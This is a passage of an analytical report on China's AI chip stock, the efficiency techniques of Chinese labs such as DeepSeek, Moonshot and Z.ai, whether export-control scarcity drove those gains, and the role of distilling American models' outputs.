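A second ChinaTalk analyst, who didn't know the first one's total, estimated how many chips China would need for the AI it uses. He estimated that serving models and running other AI systems, such as recommendation and surveillance, takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100e running around the clock, and he assumed that chips in service are busy 55% of the time. For training, he estimated that China needs 298 million chip-hours a year and that each chip provides 2,336 useful hours, assuming training clusters run for about four months a year at 80% of capacity.

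serving: 237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e

training: 298 million ÷ 2,336 ≈ 128,000 H100e

The sum, about 558,000 H100e, is the least that China could manage with. The analyst then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are in use at any moment, because others are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

This estimate matches the supply-side total almost exactly, but the match depends on the 20% figure, which comes largely from conversations with people in the field. At 10% the estimate would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. Chips' idle time between training runs is also counted twice, in both the 20% and the 2,336 hours.

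The calculation is better evidence for the lower figure. If the workloads are about right, China needs at least half a million H100 equivalents, which makes a total far below one million hard to believe. We can't use it to determine whether the total is two million or five million.

### China's share of the world's compute

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5% to about 15%, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, including Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips but excluding smuggled and rented ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where chips had ended up since 2022 and put China's share at about 10%, including chips made in China. ChinaTalk's estimate of "about an eighth" also includes chips rented abroad.

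The table adds the categories one at a time. Epoch AI estimates the world total at 20 million H100e, and all the other figures except the one for smuggling come from ChinaTalk.

| What counts as China's | Running total (H100e) | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfully bought American chips and Huawei chips | 1.2 million | 6% |
| Other Chinese-made chips as well | 1.4 million | 7% |
| Smuggled chips as well | 2.0 million | 10% |
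| Chips rented abroad as well | 3.1 million | 15% |

The third row matches the customs-based estimate, perhaps partly because Chinese import records can include chips that left another country in breach of American rules, as the Malaysian figures suggest. ChinaTalk's own total of 2.8 million is 14% of the world's, closer to a seventh than an eighth.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* also puts China's share at 15%, but the match is a coincidence. That figure, from April 2025, is China's share of the combined performance of the large clusters in one database, and it isn't meant to cover rented chips.

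Whichever share you use, American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones. Google alone owned the equivalent of about five million H100s at the end of 2025. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry.

All of these shares go out of date quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, and Nvidia's output in 2026 should exceed the world's total AI computing power at the end of 2025. To keep a 14% share of Nvidia's new output alone, China would need another 3.2 million H100e in one year, more than three times what Huawei expects to make. Some Chinese developers have looked into renting Nvidia's new Rubin chips abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia’s Rubin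 GPU in the cloud*, but since November 2026 large deals of that kind have generally needed an American licence.

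## How did Chinese labs get more out of fewer chips?

Chinese labs have reduced the arithmetic and memory that their models need, and the time that their chips sit idle. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish many of their methods, so outsiders can check some of the savings. The leading American labs disclose much less about their best models, which makes it hard to say whose methods are more efficient. But each of the main Chinese techniques closely resembles an American one.

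| Technique | Bottleneck it relieves | Where it saves | American relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic per token | Training and serving | Google developed it for language models, and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models use it |
| Compressed attention memory | Memory per conversation | Serving | Google's grouped-query attention |
| Multi-token prediction | Memory fetches per token | Serving | Researchers at Meta proposed it |
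| 8-bit training | Arithmetic speed and memory | Training and serving | Nvidia's software supports it |
| Overlapping communication with computation | Slow links between chips | Training and serving | Nvidia's training software does it too |
| Muon optimizer | Tokens needed to learn | Training | Keller Jordan and colleagues published the original |
| Sparse attention | Cost of long texts | Mostly serving | Half the layers in gpt-oss look only at nearby tokens |
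| Linear attention | Cost of long texts | Mostly serving | Nvidia's Nemotron models use a similar mixture of layers |
| 4-bit parameters | Memory | Serving | OpenAI released gpt-oss in this form |

### Mixture of experts: less arithmetic per token

A conventional "dense" model uses all its parameters to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into small networks, called experts, and uses only a few experts for each token. In most layers of DeepSeek's V3, a router scores 256 experts for each token and picks the best eight, and one more expert processes every token. As a result, V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

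DeepSeek trained V3 with roughly a tenth of the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, and V3 was the better model in DeepSeek's tests. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts training compute at 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama. Both companies used about 15 trillion tokens.

The experts sit on different chips, so the router must spread the work evenly. If it keeps choosing the same experts, their chips fall behind and the other chips sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusts each expert's score slightly after every training step, lowering it if the expert was overloaded and raising it if the expert was underused. The adjustment affects which experts the router picks, but not how much weight their outputs get.

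A mixture of experts reduces arithmetic but not the memory capacity a model needs, because any expert may be needed for the next token. At one byte per parameter, V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, so it needs at least nine H800s even before storing any conversations. It also needs many users to run efficiently. Each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, so each expert receives on average one token in 32. To give an expert as many tokens at a time as the same part of a dense model, an operator needs 32 times as many simultaneous conversations.

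### Compressed attention: less memory per conversation

A model generates each new token using attention, a mechanism that draws information from the earlier tokens. It stores numbers for each earlier token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In long conversations, this cache can fill a chip's memory and take longer to fetch than the model's parameters.

DeepSeek's answer, multi-head latent attention, compresses the stored numbers for each token into one short vector. The model learns during training how to compress them and recover what it needs. Zhao and colleagues calculate that V3 stores 70 kilobytes per token, against 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore takes up 7 gigabytes instead of 52, which one H800 could read from memory in about 2 milliseconds instead of 15. Llama's figure already includes the saving from grouped-query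 attention, an earlier technique from Google.

V3 also has a small module that predicts the token after the next one. The main model checks this prediction while it produces its next token, which takes little extra time because the chip would otherwise be waiting for data from memory. The prediction is right 80% to 90% of the time, so V3 generates text 1.8 times as fast.

### 8-bit training: faster arithmetic

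An H800 can multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and 8-bit numbers take up half the memory. But an 8-bit number can have only 256 different values, so rounding errors can build up and ruin a training run.

Outliers are one source of error. Software normally rescales a whole table of numbers so that the largest fits the 8-bit range, so a single very large number can turn many small ones into zero. DeepSeek instead rescales the numbers in small groups, such as 128 at a time, so an outlier affects only its own group.

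Addition is another source of error, because the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it sums the products of 8-bit numbers. In DeepSeek's test with sums of 4,096 products, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. DeepSeek therefore moves each partial sum to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. It also keeps the most sensitive operations, including attention and the router, at higher precision.

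DeepSeek compared 8-bit with 16-bit training on two smaller models, using about a trillion tokens, and the training error differed by less than 0.25%. Nvidia's software had supported 8-bit training for some time, but no large open model had used it before V3, according to Zhao and colleagues. American labs may have used it for closed models without announcing it.

Labs that depend on A100s or Huawei's Ascend 910Cs can't get this speed-up, because those chips lack 8-bit floating-point arithmetic.

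By 2026, Chinese labs had cut part of their models to 4 bits per parameter. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes storing the experts' parameters this way, and Moonshot does the same in Kimi K3. At 4 bits each, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 1.4 terabytes, half as much as at 8 bits. So far this saves only memory. According to DeepSeek, current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers.

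### Overlap: working around slow links

A mixture-of-experts model sends a lot of data between chips, because each token has to travel to its experts and back. This was a problem for DeepSeek, because its H800s had slowed links. Training V3 required about as much time for communication as for arithmetic, so if the chips had done one after the other, they would have spent about half their time waiting for data.

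DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, divides the work into chunks and sends the data for one chunk while the chip computes another. Nearly all the communication happens during computation, which can at best double the speed. However, 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 handle communication instead of the model's arithmetic. DualPipe also keeps two copies of the parameters in memory, although *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points to later work showing that the second copy is unnecessary.

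DeepSeek also changed the model itself to suit the H800. The experts in each layer are spread over eight servers, but the router can send each token to at most four of those servers. Each receiving server gets one copy of the token over the network between servers, then passes it between its own chips over links about three times as fast.

DeepSeek's V4 goes further, with a single program that computes, sends and receives in small waves. On both Nvidia and Huawei chips, this makes serving 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with software that does these jobs separately. The V4 report calculates that each gigabyte per second of link speed is enough to keep communication from slowing 6.1 trillion operations per second of computing. A chip that achieves 400 trillion operations per second therefore needs about 65 gigabytes per second. The H800's slowed links carry 200 in each direction, though the network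 between servers carries only about 50 per chip. Slowing the links, as the 2022 rule led Nvidia to do, is thus a weak restriction on a lab with good software.

### Checking DeepSeek-V3's training run

DeepSeek reported that V3's main training phase, called pre-training, took 2.664 million H800-hours. At six operations per active parameter per token, the work comes to

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

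Dividing by the chip time in seconds gives the average speed of each chip:

3.3 × 10^24 ÷ (2.664 million × 3,600) ≈ 343 trillion operations per second

That is 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second. The six-operations rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens in attention. With Zhao and colleagues' figure of 250 billion operations per token, the speed is about 385 trillion, or 39% of peak, which matches the speed they measured. But V3 did most of its multiplications in 8 bits, where the chip's peak is twice as high, and it reached only about 19% of that peak even though the run was carefully tuned.

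These figures are consistent with one another, but they all come from DeepSeek. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) provides an outside check by applying general formulas for training compute to a model of V3's size. It predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the total of 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek's numbers are therefore plausible without assuming a secret breakthrough or a hidden cluster.

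### What the $5.6 million covers

V3 became famous for costing $5.6 million, which is the total number of GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

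This figure is a reasonable estimate of the cost of renting the chips for the final run. DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and experiments, which add up quickly. For example, the larger of the two models used to test 8-bit training resembled DeepSeek-V2, which uses 21 billion parameters per token. Training it twice on a trillion tokens, once at each precision, would take about 2.5 × 10^23 operations, or 8% of V3's pre-training. V3 also learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's own R1 reasoning models, and the 5,000 chip-hours of post-training can hardly include the computation needed to make those models.

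The famous figure also leaves out salaries and data. The rent in it covers only about two months' share of the hardware's cost, but DeepSeek needed the whole cluster before it could start. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 H800s would cost $61 million. Zhao and colleagues estimate the network's cost at about $4,400 per connection, so the network for that many chips would have cost $9 million, which is also more than the famous figure.

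To stay competitive, a lab needs to spend many times the cost of one successful training run, as Z.ai's accounts show. The company spent $472 million on research and development in 2025, about four times its revenue, according to KrASIA's *Inside Z.ai's turnaround after falling behind in enterprise AI*. That figure includes much besides language models, but pre-training its GLM-5 model took only about $11 million if it cost as much per operation as DeepSeek's V3.

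### DeepSeek V4: reading only part of a long text

By 2026, developers wanted models that could process a million tokens at once, such as a large codebase or the record of many hours of an agent's work. In ordinary attention, the model compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons.

V4 alternates between two kinds of attention layer. A sparse layer merges every four tokens into one stored entry, which gives 250,000 entries for a text of a million tokens. A small component called an indexer, which takes little compute, scores the entries, and the model reads only the 1,024 with the highest scores. A heavily compressed layer merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries, about 7,800 for the same text. Both layers also read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most.

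DeepSeek's V4 Pro uses more parameters per token than its predecessor V3.2 (49 billion against 37 billion), but with a context of a million tokens it needs only 27% as many operations per token and 10% of the cache. The savings come mainly when serving the model and when generating text for reinforcement learning. Pre-training gains little because DeepSeek starts it with texts of about 4,000 tokens. Based on the figures for V3, comparing tokens with each other is only about a tenth of the work at that length.

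V4 Flash, the smaller version, is better evidence of progress in training. It uses 13 billion parameters per token and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, so its training took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, a quarter less than V3's. Yet before post-training it beat V3.2, a further-trained V3, on most of DeepSeek's tests, though it did worse on a few, including one coding test and one mathematics test. Better data probably contributed as much as better design, and DeepSeek lists both among the reasons.

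The compute saving is larger in serving, where V4 Flash does about a third as much arithmetic per generated token as V3. DeepSeek achieved this partly by training a small model for much longer, on about 2,500 tokens per active parameter, compared with 400 for V3. That is a sensible trade for a company with many users, because it trains the model once but serves it every day.

Training very large models can also waste compute when it becomes unstable and the team has to go back to an earlier version. DeepSeek had this problem with V4 and used two remedies. One, capping certain values inside the experts, came from OpenAI's published work. With the other, the router uses slightly older parameters to choose experts. This slows training by about 20% while it is on, so the software turns it on only when instability starts.

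### Kimi K2: learning more from each token

An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. The usual optimizer, AdamW, sizes each parameter's change separately. Muon works on a whole table of parameters at once and evens out the change, so that a few dominant patterns don't make up most of it. A model can then learn more from the same tokens, which saves training compute.

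With very large models, Muon could make attention scores grow out of control. Moonshot added a method for capping them and used the result, MuonClip, to train K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in error, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). DeepSeek later adopted Muon for V4, but V4's attention design made the cap unnecessary.

K2 also has 64 attention heads, the parts of a layer that draw information from earlier tokens, where V3 has 128. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) explains that doubling them would add 83% to the operations needed to serve the model with a text of 128,000 tokens, but would reduce its error by only 0.5% to 1.2%. Moonshot accepted a slightly worse model because it would take much less computation to run.

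### Kimi K3: a fixed-size memory

K3 has 93 layers and 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses 104 billion per token. In 69 of the layers, Moonshot replaced ordinary attention with Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention. Each of these layers keeps a table of fixed size and updates it with each token, instead of storing an entry for every token. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* gives the table's size as 128 by 128 numbers for each attention head. Computation in these layers therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the memory they need stays constant.

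A fixed table can't hold every detail of a million tokens, so the other 24 layers use full attention with DeepSeek's compressed cache. Such hybrid models now usually use full attention in about a quarter of their layers, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Since only those 24 layers have a cache that grows with the text, K3 should need roughly 74% less memory for long texts than if all 93 did. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that an earlier, much smaller Moonshot model with the same design saved up to 75% of this memory and wrote up to six times as fast at a million tokens.

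According to Moonshot's launch post, K3 has about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of K2, or improvement for a given amount of training compute. That figure combines the effects of the new attention mechanism, a sparser mixture of experts (16 of 896 are used for each token) and better data, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Late in development, an early version of K3 also did most of the team's work on speeding up the low-level programs that run on the chips. American labs can do the same with stronger models, so this is unlikely to give Moonshot a lasting advantage.

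Moonshot used its savings to build a larger model rather than a cheap one. It charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts this with R1, which DeepSeek sold at a steep discount to American models.

### GLM-5.4 and shared methods

Z.ai has instead kept its models relatively small. It claims that GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, matches models three to four times larger, a range that would include K3, which is 3.7 times as large. But total size exaggerates the difference in the computation needed to run the models, which depends on how many parameters are active for each token. *GLM-5*, Z.ai's description of an earlier model of almost the same size, gives 40 billion active parameters. If GLM-5.4 has the same number, K3 does only 2.6 times as much arithmetic per token. Z.ai's claim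 also implies a big jump in ability from GLM-5.3, which was well behind Kimi K3.1 Pro in October.

Part of Z.ai's efficiency comes from a sparse attention method that DeepSeek published in 2025 and Z.ai adopted in GLM-5. In GLM-5.2, Z.ai improved the method by running the indexer, which selects the tokens to attend to, in only one of every four layers and reusing its selections in the next three. According to SemiAnalysis, this cuts the operations per token by a factor of 2.9 at a context length of a million tokens. Moonshot has also borrowed from DeepSeek. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* traces K3's compressed cache to DeepSeek-V2 and its method of balancing experts to DeepSeek-V3.

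### How much compute the models took

The table applies the six-operations rule to each model's pre-training. It leaves out reinforcement learning, experiments and failed runs, so the real totals are higher. Moonshot's launch post gives no token count for K3, so K3's range is based on an assumed count between K2's 15.5 trillion and V4 Pro's 33 trillion.

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Pre-training operations (10^24) |
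|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 | 15 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 | 15.5 | 3.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32 | About 30.5 | 5.9 |
| GLM-5 | 40 | 28.5 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13 | 32 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 | 33 | 9.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 | 15.5 to 33 (assumed) | 10 to 21 |

K2.5 is K2 trained on about 15 trillion more tokens, according to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026). GLM-5.4 probably builds on GLM-5 in a similar way, because the two models are nearly the same size. If so, its total training compute is at least 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

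None of these runs needs an enormous cluster. At the speed DeepSeek reached with V3, 10,000 H800s could pre-train V4 Pro in about 33 days. Even K3 probably took less compute than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B two years earlier.

But the newest Chinese models also used far more compute than the older ones. K3 used between three and seven times as much as K2, and Moonshot says efficiency improved 2.5 times. K3's effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) was therefore roughly 8 to 17 times K2's. The extra compute contributed more to that increase than the better methods did, unless Moonshot trained K3 on fewer than about 12 trillion tokens, which seems unlikely.

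## Did scarcity cause these efficiency gains, and can they make up for missing chips?

A popular reading of DeepSeek's success is that the export controls backfired. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) summarizes the argument as "Scarcity fosters innovation". On this view, American engineers with plenty of chips feel little pressure to use them efficiently, while Chinese engineers have to find more efficient methods. This is right only if Chinese labs were short of compute, the shortage changed what they worked on, and their gains exceeded what they would have achieved without it.

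### Were the labs short of compute?

Chinese labs were short of compute compared with the leading American labs. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). But Chinese startups like these also have much less money, so the controls explain only part of that difference.

DeepSeek is a weaker example of scarcity than its reputation suggests. It inherited High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s, and Heim and Huang's *DeepSeek: What the Headlines Miss* mentions reports that the company also had 50,000 H800s. That would be more than two fifths of the H800s in ChinaTalk's tally for China, so the reports may be exaggerated.

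### Did the shortage change their research?

The best evidence that scarcity caused these gains is how closely V3's design fits its chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues point to DeepSeek's methods for working around the H800's slow links between chips, which a lab with full-speed H100s would have had less reason to develop. Epoch AI suggests that small labs may also take more risks with new designs because they lose less when a training run fails.

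But most of the ideas in V3 came from elsewhere. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 17 innovations behind the model. DeepSeek developed five of them, and nine of the other 12 predate the first chip rule. American labs look for savings too, because their budgets are also limited and they can put what they save into better models. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (Lin and Heim, 2025) gives Anthropic's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku as an example.

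Jin and colleagues looked for a wider shift by searching the titles and abstracts of AI papers for terms such as "quantization" and "low memory". After October 2022, China's output of papers on saving compute rose relative to America's. But the researchers subtracted one country's count from the other's without adjusting for overall growth in Chinese AI research. Suppose China publishes 200 such papers and the United States 150. If China's total output of AI papers then doubles, America's grows by half, and the share on saving compute stays the same in each country, the difference rises from 50 to 175. The data also include only three quarters before the controls, too few to show whether the shift had already begun.

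### Did DeepSeek-V3 beat the trend?

AI developers everywhere keep finding ways to do more with less compute, so equally capable models should get cheaper each year. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, or falls almost threefold each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also found a yearly fall of about threefold, but in the cost of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

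Several newer estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. This estimate includes gains from better data and from post-training, which the older estimate mostly left out. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is based on the least compute any model has needed to reach each level of capability.

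Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He called DeepSeek's V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve" in an essay quoted in *Dario Amodei — On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but anyone can check this claim by comparing V3 with older models. Training V3 took about an eleventh of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B, and about a sixth of that used for GPT-4 if the common outside estimate of 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 is right.

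| Source of the trend | Fall in compute per year | Expected over 21 months (GPT-4 to V3) | Expected over 5 months (Llama 3.1 to V3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, older estimate | 3-fold | 7-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Dario Amodei | 4-fold | 11-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Epoch AI, newer best guess | 10-fold | 56-fold | 2.6-fold |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 1,300-fold | 5.5-fold |
| V3's actual saving | | 6-fold | 11-fold |

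Measured from GPT-4, V3's saving is close to the threefold trend and below the others, though V3 was a better model than the original GPT-4, so its real saving was larger. Measured from Llama, its saving is far above all the trends, but an elevenfold saving in five months works out to more than 300-fold a year, which is hard to believe as a rate of progress. Epoch AI mentions a more extreme case. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and took about a fifth of the compute, which implies a rate of 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold, a year. Two models released close together can differ in efficiency because one company made poor choices. Meta trained Llama as a dense model when mixtures of experts were already available, so the comparison favors DeepSeek.

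A comparison of many developers is more useful. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. They estimated how scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, depend on training compute, release period and developer. They then converted each developer's advantage over small developers into a multiple of compute:

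compute factor = 10^(developer effect ÷ effect of tenfold compute)

For DeepSeek, this is 10^(0.282 ÷ 0.789) ≈ 2.3, so it did about as well as a small developer with 2.3 times the compute. That is the lowest factor among the ten major developers in the study. The factor is about 5 for Meta, 7 for Alibaba's Qwen, 10 for OpenAI and 23 for 01.AI, a Beijing startup. Chinese developers are spread across the range, which is not what you'd expect if scarcity had made them unusually efficient.

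These figures are rough, partly because the compute behind closed American models is a guess. They also combine all of a developer's models. In a separate estimate for the major developers' larger models, DeepSeek is about seven times as efficient as Meta, equal to Google and a quarter as efficient as OpenAI. The study leaves out reasoning models and ends before V4 and Kimi K3, so later Chinese models could have done better.

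DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also thought his company was behind in efficiency. He said that DeepSeek needed twice the computing power to get the same results, and that this doubled again because it learned less from its data. Heim and Huang cite Liang for a fourfold disadvantage in compute, but the words they quote describe a gap in methods, which would add to any shortage of chips.

### Fewer chips, fewer experiments

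Lin and Heim, in the RAND commentary, accept that a shortage can encourage efficiency. But they say it also limits experiments, and that developers need many failed experiments to find a method that works. If less compute led to better innovation, they argue, startups with few chips would lead the field.

That isn't a clean test, because such startups usually also have less money and fewer researchers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) makes the point better by arguing that nobody thinks Meta or OpenAI would benefit from giving up 90% of their chips. A company with plenty of chips can always limit one team to a few and ask it to be efficient, but a company with few chips can't give a team many.

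DeepSeek may have needed its large stock of chips to learn how to use fewer. Heim and Huang think DeepSeek's A100 cluster was probably crucial for the trial and error behind the company's methods.

### How much compute does a new method take?

Barnett tried to measure this for 36 innovations used in Llama 3, V3 and the earlier models they built on. For each one, Barnett added up the operations needed to train every model in the original paper. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the innovations took almost no operations. Many of these were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers could check them without training a whole model.

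Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a cap on compute. About half would have been possible with the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half with no more than eight H100s at a time. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow Chinese labs' progress in algorithms, since those labs have thousands of chips.

The recent innovations in the catalogue used much more compute, though. At least seven of the eight from 2024 took more compute than GPT-2. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount required has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett expects that by 2028 a typical innovation could involve about 1,000 H100s.

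Even these amounts are manageable one at a time. DeepSeek's compressed attention took about 1.6 × 10^23 operations to develop, or 5% of the compute used to pre-train V3. 2,048 H800s could do that in less than three days at the speed of the V3 run. But the catalogue covers only published experiments, and Allen told Congress that DeepSeek ran hundreds of experiments before V3's final training run. A hundred experiments as large as the attention work would occupy the same chips for more than eight months. Most were probably smaller, but a chip shortage would limit how many a lab could run. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can read about other labs' discoveries.

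Barnett's figures could also overstate what innovation requires. Researchers with fewer chips would probably run smaller tests and abandon bad ideas sooner.

### Some methods pay off only at scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, distinguish methods that help at any scale from those that pay off only with a lot of compute. They trained small language models, adding one method at a time, and measured how quickly each version reached the error that the basic model had after 50,000 steps:

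compute-equivalent gain = steps for the basic model ÷ steps with the new method

With rotary position embeddings, the smaller model needed only about 27,000 steps, a gain of 1.87. A gain below 1 means the method wasted compute.

| Method | What it does | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Keeps numbers inside the model in a steady range | 1.84 | 1.42 |
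| Rotary position embeddings | Marks the position of each token | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Reduces memory traffic on the chip | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three of the above | | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Shrinks the memory of earlier tokens | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Skips some earlier tokens | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Multi-query and sparse attention clearly hurt the smaller model but made little difference to the larger one, as you'd expect of methods that need scale. Sparse attention's gain in the larger model may have been higher than 0.96, because that model ended with a lower error than the basic version, which should give a gain of at least 1. FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 without reducing the number of operations.

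Results from two tiny models are weak evidence about frontier training. The combined gain from the methods that supposedly help at any scale also fell by almost half as the model grew. Sanderson and colleagues use older papers to estimate the gains at large scale, which they put at 20- to 50-fold for the transformer and 7- to 11-fold for mixtures of experts. If those figures are about right, a lab with few chips can keep finding modest improvements but will struggle to test the most valuable ones. A lab with many chips can also search more widely for the modest ones.

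Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the effect of scale more directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but the team's small-scale experiments could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Much of the difference came from methods whose advantage grows with compute. Epoch AI reports that in these experiments the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. At that rate, a lab with ten times the compute gets about 2.6 times as large an efficiency gain from the same invention. These runs used less than a millionth of V3's compute, so the pattern may not hold at the frontier.

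A long shortage might still push researchers towards methods that suit small training runs, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests. This version of the scarcity argument is more plausible because it only requires Chinese labs to make a different kind of progress, not more progress overall.

### Why shared methods don't close the gap

Even a method that works equally well at every scale doesn't close a gap in compute once everyone has it. Suppose an American lab has ten times the compute of a Chinese one, which invents a method that triples efficiency. The ratio of their effective compute changes as follows:

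before the invention: 10 ÷ 1 = 10

while only the Chinese lab uses it: 10 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3

once both use it: 30 ÷ 3 = 10

The Chinese lab can now build models that used to be out of its reach, which Heim and Huang call the access effect. But the American lab can also build better models, which they call the performance effect.

The leading Chinese developers publish many of their best methods, though secrecy would preserve their advantage. American labs can use these methods in their next training run. American labs keep more of their own methods secret, but usually not for long. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one frontier lab jumps ahead and the others work out what it did. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several labs followed within months. Publishing does let Chinese labs run fewer experiments, since Z.ai and Moonshot could build on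 DeepSeek's work instead of repeating it, but American labs can read the same papers.

Methods that suit poor hardware are a partial exception. Suppose two chips each need one hour to compute, but one also needs an hour to communicate, while the other has links twice as fast and needs only half an hour. If they compute first and then communicate, the first chip takes two hours and the second takes one and a half. If they communicate while they compute, both finish in one hour. This removes the disadvantage of slow links, but not the disadvantage of having a tenth as many chips.

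To make up for a tenfold compute shortage with better methods alone, a Chinese lab would need a tenfold lead in efficiency that its rivals couldn't copy. Mertens and colleagues find differences that large between developers, but mostly in small models. Among the best models, they attribute 80% to 90% of the differences in performance to training compute, and compute remained the main factor when they left out the most speculative estimates for closed models. Epoch AI also doubts that new or copied methods can make up for such a shortage, and thinks Chinese labs gain more from training on the outputs of American models.

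## How much do Chinese models owe to the outputs of American ones?

Training on another model's outputs, called distillation, lets a lab benefit from compute that someone else has already used. American companies accuse Chinese labs of doing this secretly, on a huge scale, with models such as Claude and GPT. There is a good deal of evidence that this happened, but distillation probably explains only part of how Chinese labs have stayed so close to American ones.

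### Why learning from a stronger model saves compute

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) to give the same answers as a stronger one (the teacher). The original 2015 method also used the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next word. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal these probabilities, so a competitor has to train on the text alone, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* in Interconnects, the newsletter of Nathan Lambert, who works on the American open model Olmo.

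The saving comes from skipping the search for good answers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts, and that each attempt takes 20,000 tokens. It has to write about two million tokens to find one solution worth learning from. At two operations per parameter per token for writing and six for training, the work comes to:

without a teacher: 2 × 2,000,000 + 6 × 20,000 = 4.12 million operations per parameter

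with a teacher: 6 × 20,000 = 0.12 million operations per parameter

The student's developer does about a thirty-fourth of the work, because the teacher's developer has already paid for the failed attempts.

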